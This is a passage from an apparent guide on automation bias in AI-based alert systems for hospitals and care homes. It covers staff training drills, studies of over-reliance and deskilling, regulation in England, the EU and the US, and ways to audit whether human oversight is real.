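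In the table below, "concern" means what the worker thinks after seeing the person, or speaking to them if the worker is far away. If there is no alert, it also includes anything the worker or a relative has noticed.

| Alert? | Concern? | On a hospital ward | In a care home or private house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Call at the urgency the score requires, or higher. Report both the score and what you have seen. If nobody comes in time, call the next person | Ring 999 if the person is in immediate danger. Otherwise call the on-call nurse or 111, agree a time for the reply, and keep checking the person |
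| Yes | No | Repeat the readings and look for a faulty sensor. If NEWS2 still requires a review, request it and explain why you are less worried. Ask whether the patient needs a different threshold | Check the sensor, record what you found, close the alert and set a time to look again |
| No | Yes | Call anyway, and say that the score is low but you are worried. If the team does not respond, use Martha's Rule | Make the same calls as if there had been an alert. Put the concern on the list of open alerts so that the next shift sees it |
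| No | No | Keep to the planned readings and rounds, and ask the patient whether they feel better or worse | Keep to the planned rounds or visits, and ask the person or their family whether anything has changed |

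## Training staff and keeping their skills

A new care worker can learn to accept and close an alert on a phone in a few minutes. Learning when the system is likely to be wrong takes longer, and learning to recognise an ill resident without it may take years. Each skill needs to be taught and tested separately, even if a single course is meant to cover all three.

| Aim | What staff learn | How they practise | How to test them |
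|---|---|---|---|
| Operate the system | What each message means, how to accept, close and pass on an alert, and how to test a sensor | They handle test alerts on the phone they will carry | The worker deals with a test alert from start to finish without help |
| Know when it fails | What the sensors cannot detect, what causes false alerts, and how the display looks when a sensor is dead | They take part in drills with a wrong alert and with a missing one | An observer records whether the worker examines the person, and whether she finds someone the system has missed |
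| Work without it | How illness shows in older people, what is normal for each resident, and when to call for help | They do rounds without the phone | The worker names the residents she is worried about, and a senior colleague who has just seen them compares notes |

Operating the system is the easiest part to teach and sign off, so it can take up time needed for the rest of the training. Marc Perkins-Carrillo, who leads nursing informatics at a cancer centre in Florida, argues in *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care* (Becker's Hospital Review) that training must cover more than how to click through a dashboard. A worker can handle every alert correctly and still fail to act on a problem that doesn't trigger one.

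### Being warned of failures and meeting them

Training cannot prevent automation bias altogether, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, but some kinds of training seem to reduce it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check an automated aid more if they have seen it fail. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only some participants saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though the training did not remove the problem completely. They also monitored the system no more closely than the others when the aid reported no fault.

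A companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), used missed faults instead of wrong diagnoses. It analysed results from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a diagnostic aid. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half the students, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on what they had detected. For the other half, the aid reported all ten. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed one.

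| What students did in the test | Met missed faults in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up system data before a fault, while all seemed well | 19 times a minute | 14 times a minute |
| Failed to notice the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

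Training with missed faults reduced omission errors, where people overlook a problem because no alert sounded, but not commission errors, where they follow a wrong alert. A care home that drills its staff only on missed alerts or only on wrong alerts should expect them to keep making the other kind of error.

The students who had only heard a warning improved sharply after the first miss, from 80% to 22%, presumably because they had seen the system fail badly. One failure they knew about helped them as much as the training had helped the others. Care staff may never hear about a missed event, so a drill may be the only time they see one.

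The groups were tiny (the 80% is 8 people out of 10). The test followed the training within hours, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Checking was also not always enough, since about one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to disprove it.

Staff may start ignoring true alerts if they encounter the system mostly in drills where it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than experience of it working.

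### Doctors who had taken an AI course

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

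Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% when half the recommendations were faulty. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

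These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because the second group also received sound advice on three cases. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on those three, they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done. The course might have halved the damage or made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to give both faulty and sound advice to trained and untrained doctors. The trial does show that plenty of over-reliance remained after 20 hours of training, which is a warning to any employer who counts a shorter online module as a safeguard.

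A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested extra help for doctors as they made decisions. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

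The traffic light gave doctors new evidence about each case, as well as a reminder to be careful, because it was based on the average rating of three other language models. This may explain why it helped, while a similarity score from the same system did little for people in the face-matching experiments. In a care home, the care worker is usually the only source of a second opinion on a bed sensor.

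### How little of the evidence observes nurses' decisions

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Hassan, 2026) reviews 34 publications and concludes that AI education helps nurses decide faster and more accurately, but its sources provide little evidence for this. Thirty are reviews or general articles, one is a plan for a study, and only three collected original data. One of those three is qualitative. Another, by Liaw and colleagues, used AI in virtual reality to train staff to communicate with other professions, so it provides little evidence on whether nurses learn to recognise a wrong alert.

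Alsolamy and colleagues do not separate nurses' self-rated confidence from observations of their decisions. But at most three of the 34 publications could have observed decisions directly, though some of the reviews may draw on other studies that did.

Staff confidence is a poor substitute for observed decisions, because it can rise while judgement stays the same, as it did in the face-matching experiments. A questionnaire about decision-making can be just as uninformative. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 210 intensive care nurses in Egypt completed a questionnaire that placed them between an analytic and an intuitive style, but the researchers stress that a higher score does not mean better decisions. About 81% of the nurses had received some training or support in using AI tools, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between this and how much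 care the nurses said they had missed. The training question was yes-or-no, so a "yes" could mean anything from a ten-minute demonstration to a full course.

Teachers can observe decisions without much equipment. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised diagnosis using a web application with a built-in chatbot. Nurses could train in a similar way with a simulated patient and a set of alerts, some of them wrong.

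### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

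Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so an adenoma might have gone unnoticed in about one patient in 17. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The main objection is that the study was not randomised, so a different season or mix of patients could account for some of the fall. Three months is also a short time. The doctors may also have kept their ability but searched less carefully. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Troya and others in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. A habit of looking less would be easier to reverse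 than a lost skill, but patients would be no better off until it was reversed.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same effect at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a result they could record without waiting for a laboratory.

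| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the clinics removed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a drop from 28% to about 23%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also did no better while using the software, and people who hardly use a system's advice have little reason to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss. Some also did very few procedures in the last phase.

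A study by Okumura and colleagues also counts against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues report that doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years of the study.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while still using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is removed. If so, care homes are closer to the Polish case, because staff have the system on most nights but must manage without it when the network fails or when they cover a floor without sensors. However, the doctors in both studies were looking for growths on a screen, which is a much narrower skill than noticing that a resident is unwell.

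A system may still be worth buying even if it causes some deskilling. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice the size of the loss seen in Poland. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often staff have to work without the system.

### Never acquiring the skill

A worker who has lost a skill may remember what she used to check, and her manager can compare her with her own earlier results. Refresher training might help her. A newcomer who has always had the system has no earlier results and may not realise that there is anything to notice beyond the alerts, so she needs to learn the skill from the beginning.

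New staff may have to work without alerts at a difficult moment. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, argued that when an operator has to take over from an automated process, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs more than average skill. On a night when the sensors fail, an inexperienced care worker has to do full rounds, decide who is ill and deal with the fault.

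Skill also helps people resist wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than one would expect from a system in use, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice.

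Learning with AI does not always leave people less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had first trained with AI later achieved better quality measures. With so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could have produced this result, but it is plausible because the software marks a growth while the trainee is looking at it, which may teach her what growths look like. A phone message such as "Room 9: restless" teaches a new care worker much less, unless a colleague goes with her and points out what to look for.

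Nursing leaders worry about AI's effect on nurses' judgement at every level of experience. Marc Benoy, chief nursing informatics officer at Summa Health in Ohio, told Becker's Hospital Review that without the right training, AI can "quietly reshape how nurses think, act and care". He and the leaders from other hospitals were giving their opinions and did not offer measurements.

Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 86% of surveyed social workers who had graduated in the past five years had received no specific preparation for using AI in practice. The survey had only 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers and fewer still from recent graduates. The tools respondents used were mostly chatbots, virtual assistants and software for transcribing and writing case notes, not monitoring alerts. Of the social workers, 24% had used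 generative AI without direction from their employer, so some were working out its limits for themselves. Educators often treated AI as a matter of academic integrity, much as Hartin and Baretta found in nursing.

### A training plan for a care home with high turnover

Suppose the invented home with 40 residents employs 30 care staff, and ten leave and are replaced each year. If the home trained everyone on one day a year, a new starter would wait six months on average for training, and someone who left after five months might never attend. Training therefore has to start at induction and continue in short sessions throughout the year.

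A new worker should begin with several rounds beside an experienced colleague, without the phone, so that she gets to know the residents before she sees the system's reports on them. She should then have a two-hour session on the system, in which the trainer sets off each type of alert, shows her how an unplugged sensor appears on the display, and names the dangers that no sensor in the building can detect, such as low blood sugar in a sleeping resident. An agency worker on her first night can't do all this. She needs a one-page sheet with the same list of dangers, the names of the residents most at risk and the number to call, and she should do full rounds whatever the display shows.

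In the wrong-alert drill, a colleague plays a resident lying in bed in an unoccupied room, and the trainer sends an alert such as "Room 14: out of bed". Sometimes the resident is well, and the worker should examine her, find that the bed mat has slipped, and record the checks. At other times the resident's speech is slurred, and a worker who sees her in bed and closes the alert has caught the system's mistake but missed a possible stroke. The drill ends when the worker closes the alert properly or calls for help, with the trainer playing the call handler.

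For the silent-failure drill, the trainer unplugs the sensor in an empty room shortly before a planned round, and a colleague sits on the floor beside the bed. The trainer records whether the worker on the round finds the colleague, how long it takes, and whether the worker then reports the dead sensor and tells other staff to go back to full rounds. The home should never switch off a real resident's sensor for a drill. Staff should know that drills happen but not when, and the trainer should stop at once if a real resident needs help.

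Each worker would do one drill every three months. The first three drills each year would cover a wrong alert, a silent failure and a true alert, in an order she can't predict, and the fourth would repeat whichever she found hardest. The true alert is there so that she doesn't learn to expect the system to be wrong.

Twice a year, each worker also does a round without the phone while a senior colleague carries it and answers any alerts. The senior colleague sees the same residents separately, and both write down how worried they are about each resident and why. They then compare their lists with the system's alerts. If the two of them disagree about a resident, they should go back to that resident together, because the senior colleague may be the one who is wrong.

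A single drill is weak evidence about one person, because a worker who overlooks half of all silent failures still has an even chance of passing. Results are more useful when combined across the whole home. If 6 of the 30 staff fail to find the colleague on the floor, the home's failure rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. This is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to rank staff or detect a small improvement.

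Staff should also have refreshers after any change to the software or its threshold, and after any long absence. When the system misses a real event, the manager should tell every shift about it within days, without naming the resident. This takes little effort, and the students' improvement after a single miss suggests it could be as useful as a drill.

| Part of the plan | What the evidence supports | What is inference |
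|---|---|---|
| Getting to know residents before seeing alerts | People who judged a case before seeing AI advice were less misled by wrong advice | The same holds for learning over several weeks |
| Wrong-alert drill | People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly | Care staff respond in the same way, and follow fewer wrong alerts as a result |
| Silent-failure drill | People who met missed faults in training were much less likely to overlook the next one | The effect lasts for months and carries over to rounds |
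| Unaided assessment | Researchers can measure unaided skill, and one of the colonoscopy studies found a decline | Two rounds a year are enough to detect a decline or prevent one |
| Refreshers | One known failure can change behaviour quickly | Three months is the right interval |

The plan would take about 95 hours of care workers' time a year: 20 for induction sessions, 30 for 15-minute drills and 45 for 45-minute unaided rounds. If a trainer or senior colleague is present throughout, the total doubles to 190 hours, or less than four hours a week. This does not include the rounds that new starters do beside a colleague. A home that cannot spare this time should keep the silent-failure drill, because staff already get feedback on false alerts whenever they visit a resident who is fine. It should run the first set of these drills before any other training, to give a baseline for later results.

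## Checking that human oversight is real

A drill in which a trainer arranges for the system to miss someone shows whether a worker can find that person. Managers and inspectors also need to know whether staff use their own judgement on an ordinary night. Regulators in England, the European Union and the United States all want people to stay in control of decisions that AI informs, but they have mostly left hospitals and care providers to work out how to check this.

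### What the rules require

England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), last updated its expectations for AI in May 2026. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* says that AI can enhance human decisions but not replace them, and that providers should continuously monitor and evaluate what it produces. CQC does not approve individual products, but it links its principles to regulations it already enforces, including those on safe care and good governance. It could therefore act against a home that relied on a faulty sensor and left residents unsafe. It is still working out how its inspectors should assess and rate services that use AI. One of the risks it lists is that human oversight adds to staff workload.

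On 20 November 2026 the government published its first guidance on AI across children's and adults' social care in England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), with a quick guide for practitioners. The guidance is non-statutory and mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. In the press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a chief social worker welcomed the guidance for keeping professional judgement central and said that organisations must take responsibility for governing the use of AI.

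The examples in the press release mostly involve paperwork, such as transcribing conversations and summarising case notes. Similarly, the Department of Health and Social Care's September guidance told providers that a member of staff must check any care plan that AI helps to write. Reviewing a document is fairly easy to define, because the worker can read and correct it before anyone uses it. But a care worker who gets an alert at 3 a.m. may have to act before she can be sure whether it is right.

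The EU's AI Act directly addresses over-reliance. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any situation, and stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that audits its alerts once a year would lose half the evidence if it kept logs for only six months.

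These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Early warning software on a ward is often a medical device, so the 2028 date is likely to apply to it. A simple movement sensor for the home may not count as high-risk. The Act is not law in England, but suppliers who sell in both England and the EU may well design one product to comply with it.

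The EU has required organisations to train staff in "AI literacy" since February 2025, but the July reform softened this duty. Organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and need only take measures to support its development.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides which alert software to regulate as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final guidance from January, explains when software for health professionals falls outside the definition. Such software must meet all of these criteria:

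- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory signals or continuous measurements from a sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading.
- It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that interprets a continuous signal from a wearable monitor therefore remains a regulated device. The FDA also gives the example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software predicts future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

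Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, any software for time-critical decisions automatically counted as a device. The FDA has now removed most of that wording. According to the National Law Review, it will instead consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026 FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* links this to the agency's view that automation bias is more likely when professionals lack time to consider other information. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that urgent alerts are not exempt, contrary to what some readers have concluded, because several of the FDA's own examples still treat time-critical use as a reason to regulate. An alert that predicts sepsis in the next few hours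 would probably still count as a device.

Most of these rules address whether people are able to oversee a system, but a nurse with training, authority and a working stop button can still follow every alert. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The training experiments described earlier suggest that awareness is not enough, since students who had heard that their aid could fail still followed its wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

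### What counts as meaningful review

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence held in July and August 2026 with four technology suppliers, two sector organisations and 54 people at a meeting for councils. Contributors widely supported having a "human in the loop", meaning a person who reviews what the AI produces. But they asked what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in a busy service, and how much auditing is enough. They also worried that an AI summary could shape a social worker's opinion while she remained formally accountable for it. Lacey describes the report as an intelligence briefing, not formal research, and some of the contributors sell AI products.

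IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart may name the person responsible, but it doesn't show whether they have ever examined an output or disagreed with one.

A university hospital in western Romania does more, by auditing what its nurses record. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, studied 87 nurses who were responsible for answering alerts from the hospital's AI early warning system on 16 wards. The software scores patients continuously and sends alerts to the nursing station. The researchers took ten of each nurse's interactions with it, from December 2025 to February 2026, and checked them against the hospital's procedure:

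- The nurse recorded that a person had verified the output before acting on it.
- She recorded the name and version of the software.
- Where the procedure required it, she noted that the patient or a representative knew AI had contributed to the decision.
- She reported any implausible output as an incident.
- She did not transfer identifiable patient data to an AI tool that the hospital had not approved.

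Only 44 nurses (50.6%) met every requirement in all ten interactions, but each had to pass 50 checks. If every check had an independent 98.6% chance of success, about half the nurses would fail at least one, so this result doesn't show that half were careless. Lapses probably cluster, though, since a nurse who doesn't know to record the version number will leave it out every time.

The larger problem is that the audit mostly measures what nurses write. A nurse can pass by writing "verified" without leaving her desk, or fail for forgetting the version number after examining her patient thoroughly. Tănase and colleagues say the result measures agreement with one hospital's procedure, not clinically appropriate use. The AI Act's oversight duties were not in force at the time, so the audit doesn't measure compliance with them either.

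In the study, 70% of nurses who had attended a course on AI rules and data protection followed the procedure, compared with 36% of the others. This link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the groups to make them more comparable (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 4.90). The link with scores on a test of AI law was stronger, and each extra 10 points went with about five times the odds of following the procedure (5.16, 2.04 to 13.06). However, nurses took the test after the audited period, and some had already received feedback from the hospital's audits, so good record-keeping may have led to knowledge of the rules instead of the other way round. Nurses who know what a record must contain may well write better records, but the study doesn't show whether they are also better at spotting a wrong alert.

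### Why an override rate alone shows nothing

Software can log overrides automatically, which makes them easy to count. But a manager needs to know when the system was wrong before concluding that a very low override rate means staff follow it blindly, or that a very high one means they ignore it.

Suppose a system gives a yes-or-no answer about each of 200 patients on each of two wards, and is wrong about 40 patients per ward. Staff on each ward override 40 of the answers, a rate of 20%. On one ward they override the 40 wrong answers, so every final decision is right. On the other they override 40 right answers and accept all the wrong ones, so 120 of the 200 final decisions (60%) are right.

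Setting a target for the override rate would make it even less useful as evidence of independent thought. If managers wanted a rate of at least 10%, staff could reach it by rejecting every tenth answer at random. With a system that is right 80% of the time, four out of five of those overrides would be mistakes. The rate can also fall because the system has improved and staff have less to override.

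### An audit of 200 cases

To find out how a system affects judgement, an auditor has to know what the worker thought before she saw the output, what the output was, what she finally decided, and what the right answer turned out to be.

In an invented audit, hospital staff assess 200 patients and record whether each needs an urgent review. They then see the system's answer and record a final decision. Senior clinicians who have not seen the system's answers decide which patients needed an urgent review. The system is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. In this example, staff never change their minds when the system agrees with them.

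| | System right (160 cases) | System wrong (40 cases) | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff right before seeing the output | 130 | 28 | 158 (79%) |
| Staff change from wrong to right | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Staff change from right to wrong | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Staff right in their final decision | 148 | 19 | 167 (83.5%) |

Staff accuracy rises from 79% to 83.5%, which is also higher than the system's 80% alone. But when the system was wrong, staff gave up 9 of the 28 correct views they had started with (32%), which is a direct measure of over-reliance. The audit also measures under-reliance. When the system was right, staff corrected 18 of the 30 wrong views they had started with and kept the other 12.

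The log for these 200 cases would show 31 overrides, a rate of 15.5%, and 19 of them would be right. If another ward had the same system and the same override rate, but only 9 of its 31 overrides were right, its final accuracy would be 73.5%, which is worse than the system alone.

Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. The 9 lost views might all concern patients who needed an urgent review, while the 18 corrections only spared people an unnecessary one. The system could then be doing more harm than good despite the better total, so the auditor should report how serious each change was.

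An audit this small can reveal a serious problem but not measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the 32% figure runs from about 16% to 52%. The overall improvement is also uncertain. If changes of mind were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The audit may also make staff look more independent than they are, because committing to a view first seems to protect people from wrong advice, as it did for the trainee teachers described earlier, and staff on a normal shift don't usually commit to one first. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look with no AI involved, so the system may not have caused all 9 lost views. A comparison group that thinks again without seeing any output would show how many it did cause.

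If 2% of patients deteriorate, a random audit sample of 200 patients will include only about four who do. An auditor can deliberately include more of them, but should not then present the overall accuracy in that sample as the ward's normal accuracy.

### Missed events, response times and test alerts

The 40 wrong outputs include both false alerts and missed events, which staff may handle very differently. Suppose 25 were false alerts and 15 were missed events. Staff started with the right view in 18 of the false alerts and gave it up in 3 of those (17%). They started with the right view in 10 of the missed events and gave it up in 6 of those (60%). The combined figure of 32% would hide that these staff usually question a false alert but tend to drop a concern when the system gives no alert.

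An auditor who samples only from the alert log will see none of the events the system missed. *MDEF-AI* describes the same gap in incident reports, where a problem missed by the system and then by a clinician is recorded only as the clinician's omission. It also points out that asking for an independent view before showing an alert can't help when there is no alert to prompt the question. Worry scores recorded for every patient at fixed times, like those in Romero-Brufau's study, would avoid this problem.

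To review real emergencies, a reviewer can take every fall, emergency transfer and unexpected death, and check whether there was an alert and when a member of staff last saw the person. The omission error rate is the share of events without an alert in which staff failed to act in time. In the invented care home, rounds found 60% of events, so a rate of around 40% would suggest that staff were looking as carefully as before. If they missed 12 of 20 such events, the rate would be a worrying 60%, but with so few events the confidence interval (36% to 81%) still includes 40%. A small home would need to collect figures over a longer period or combine them with those of similar homes.

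Response time should be measured from when the alert goes out until someone reaches the person, not until someone presses "accept". The reviewer should look at the slowest tenth of responses as well as the median, because the median barely reflected the longest delays in the Philadelphia hospital. Very fast responses can also be a bad sign. If a worker dismisses an alert after four seconds and the room is a minute's walk away, she did not visit first, unless she was already there. The reviewer can easily calculate the share of alerts that staff close faster than anyone could have reached the room, without knowing which alerts were true. This share would also help separate careful overrides from reflex ones.

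Timing staff in this way is a form of surveillance, and they may resent it. If managers use the figures to discipline individuals, staff can easily wait a minute before pressing the button. It would be better to report results for a whole ward or home, and to ask about causes before drawing conclusions. A cluster of four-second dismissals, for example, may only mean that one bed sensor is broken.

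A manager can send a test alert about an invented problem to see whether anyone comes. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the manager knows the right answer in advance. If a home sends one a week for a year and nobody comes to 5 of the 52, the failure rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 21%. One test a week would add less than 4% to the roughly 27 false alerts a week at the middle threshold, so it should not make alarm fatigue much worse.

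The test still takes a worker away from real residents. The invented home averages 0.8 emergencies a night. If a test takes five minutes of a ten-hour night, there is about a 0.7% chance that a real emergency will begin during it. With weekly tests, this would happen about once every three years, which is often enough to plan for. The rules for drills apply here too: staff know that tests happen but not when, and nobody interferes with real alerts. Some further limits are:

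- The manager uses an empty room or a colleague, and never wakes, moves or treats a resident for a test.
- Someone else covers real alerts during the test, and the manager cancels it if staff are already stretched.
- Residents and families also know that tests take place.
- The manager tells the worker straight afterwards that it was a test, and does not punish her for a single failure.

Testing staff by giving them deliberately wrong advice about a real patient's treatment is never acceptable, because someone might follow it. Recorded cases or a simulated patient can be used instead. In the American trial with 571 patients, researchers hid true alerts from some staff. This can be justified in a study with ethical approval while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but not as a manager's routine check.

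### Who answers for a wrong decision

The Scottish Social Services Council, which regulates care workers in Scotland, tells them in *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026): "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." It says they should check recommendations before acting on them and report any problems to their manager. According to Tănase and colleagues, nurses in Romania similarly have a personal duty of care and documentation that an algorithm's recommendation does not displace. CQC, however, warns that accountability and liability can be unclear when something goes wrong.

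One argument for holding staff responsible is that it makes them more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They made some students accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy, and others for something narrower, such as response speed or keeping a marker on its target, or for nothing in particular. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for the narrower goals did not have the same benefit.

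This suggests that what managers measure could affect how well staff check. A home that holds its night staff accountable only for answering alerts within two minutes may get quick answers without better judgement. But the students had one short task and nothing to fear from their answers. A care worker who expects to be blamed for wrongly overriding an alert might follow the system more closely, since "I followed the alert" is an easy defence.

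In a flight simulation study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that an employer can create that feeling.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, makes a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame and so protects the system, even if that person had little control over what it did. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes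 than on the design that made those mistakes likely.

A care worker on a night shift fits this description. She did not choose the sensor, set its threshold or decide how many people would be on duty, but her name is beside the missed check. If the system gave no alert, the gap in incident reports that *MDEF-AI* describes makes the system's part even harder to see. The same concern has come up with AI transcription. Eichler (2026) reports that Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, after a study of 39 social workers in 17 councils, warned that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk for AI errors. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) adds that the social workers had little training or guidance.

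Elish's argument does not excuse everyone who is close to a failure. On the Essex ward where Morgan-Rose Hart harmed herself, someone falsified the observation record, and no fault in the camera system could justify that. But most of the ward's staff had no training in the system, and punishing one person would not have fixed that. A fair review has to ask who was in a position to prevent each part of what went wrong:

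- **The worker:** Did she see the person, report what she found and call for help when she was worried?
- **The manager:** Were there enough staff to answer the alerts and keep up the rounds, and had they practised with the system?
- **The organisation:** Who chose the threshold, and did anyone check how many events the system was missing?
- **The supplier:** Did it disclose the system's known weaknesses, and what did it do about earlier reports of the same fault?

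The review can answer these questions only if the service has kept the alert log and a record of the threshold and software version in use that night, the staffing level, the number of other open alerts and what the display was showing. Without that record, the worker's notes may be the only detailed account, and her omissions will be the easiest to find.

### Mandatory responses and the authority to override

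An employer has good reasons to make some responses compulsory. Sepsis can become fatal within hours, and a tired nurse who has seen twenty false alerts may dismiss the next one without looking. A fixed rule gives every patient the same minimum response, whoever is on duty. It also lets the employer check whether staff complied, although the late readings in the Oxford hospitals show that staff don't always follow a rule. Most nurses already work under rules like this, such as the urgent review that NEWS2 requires at 5 points.

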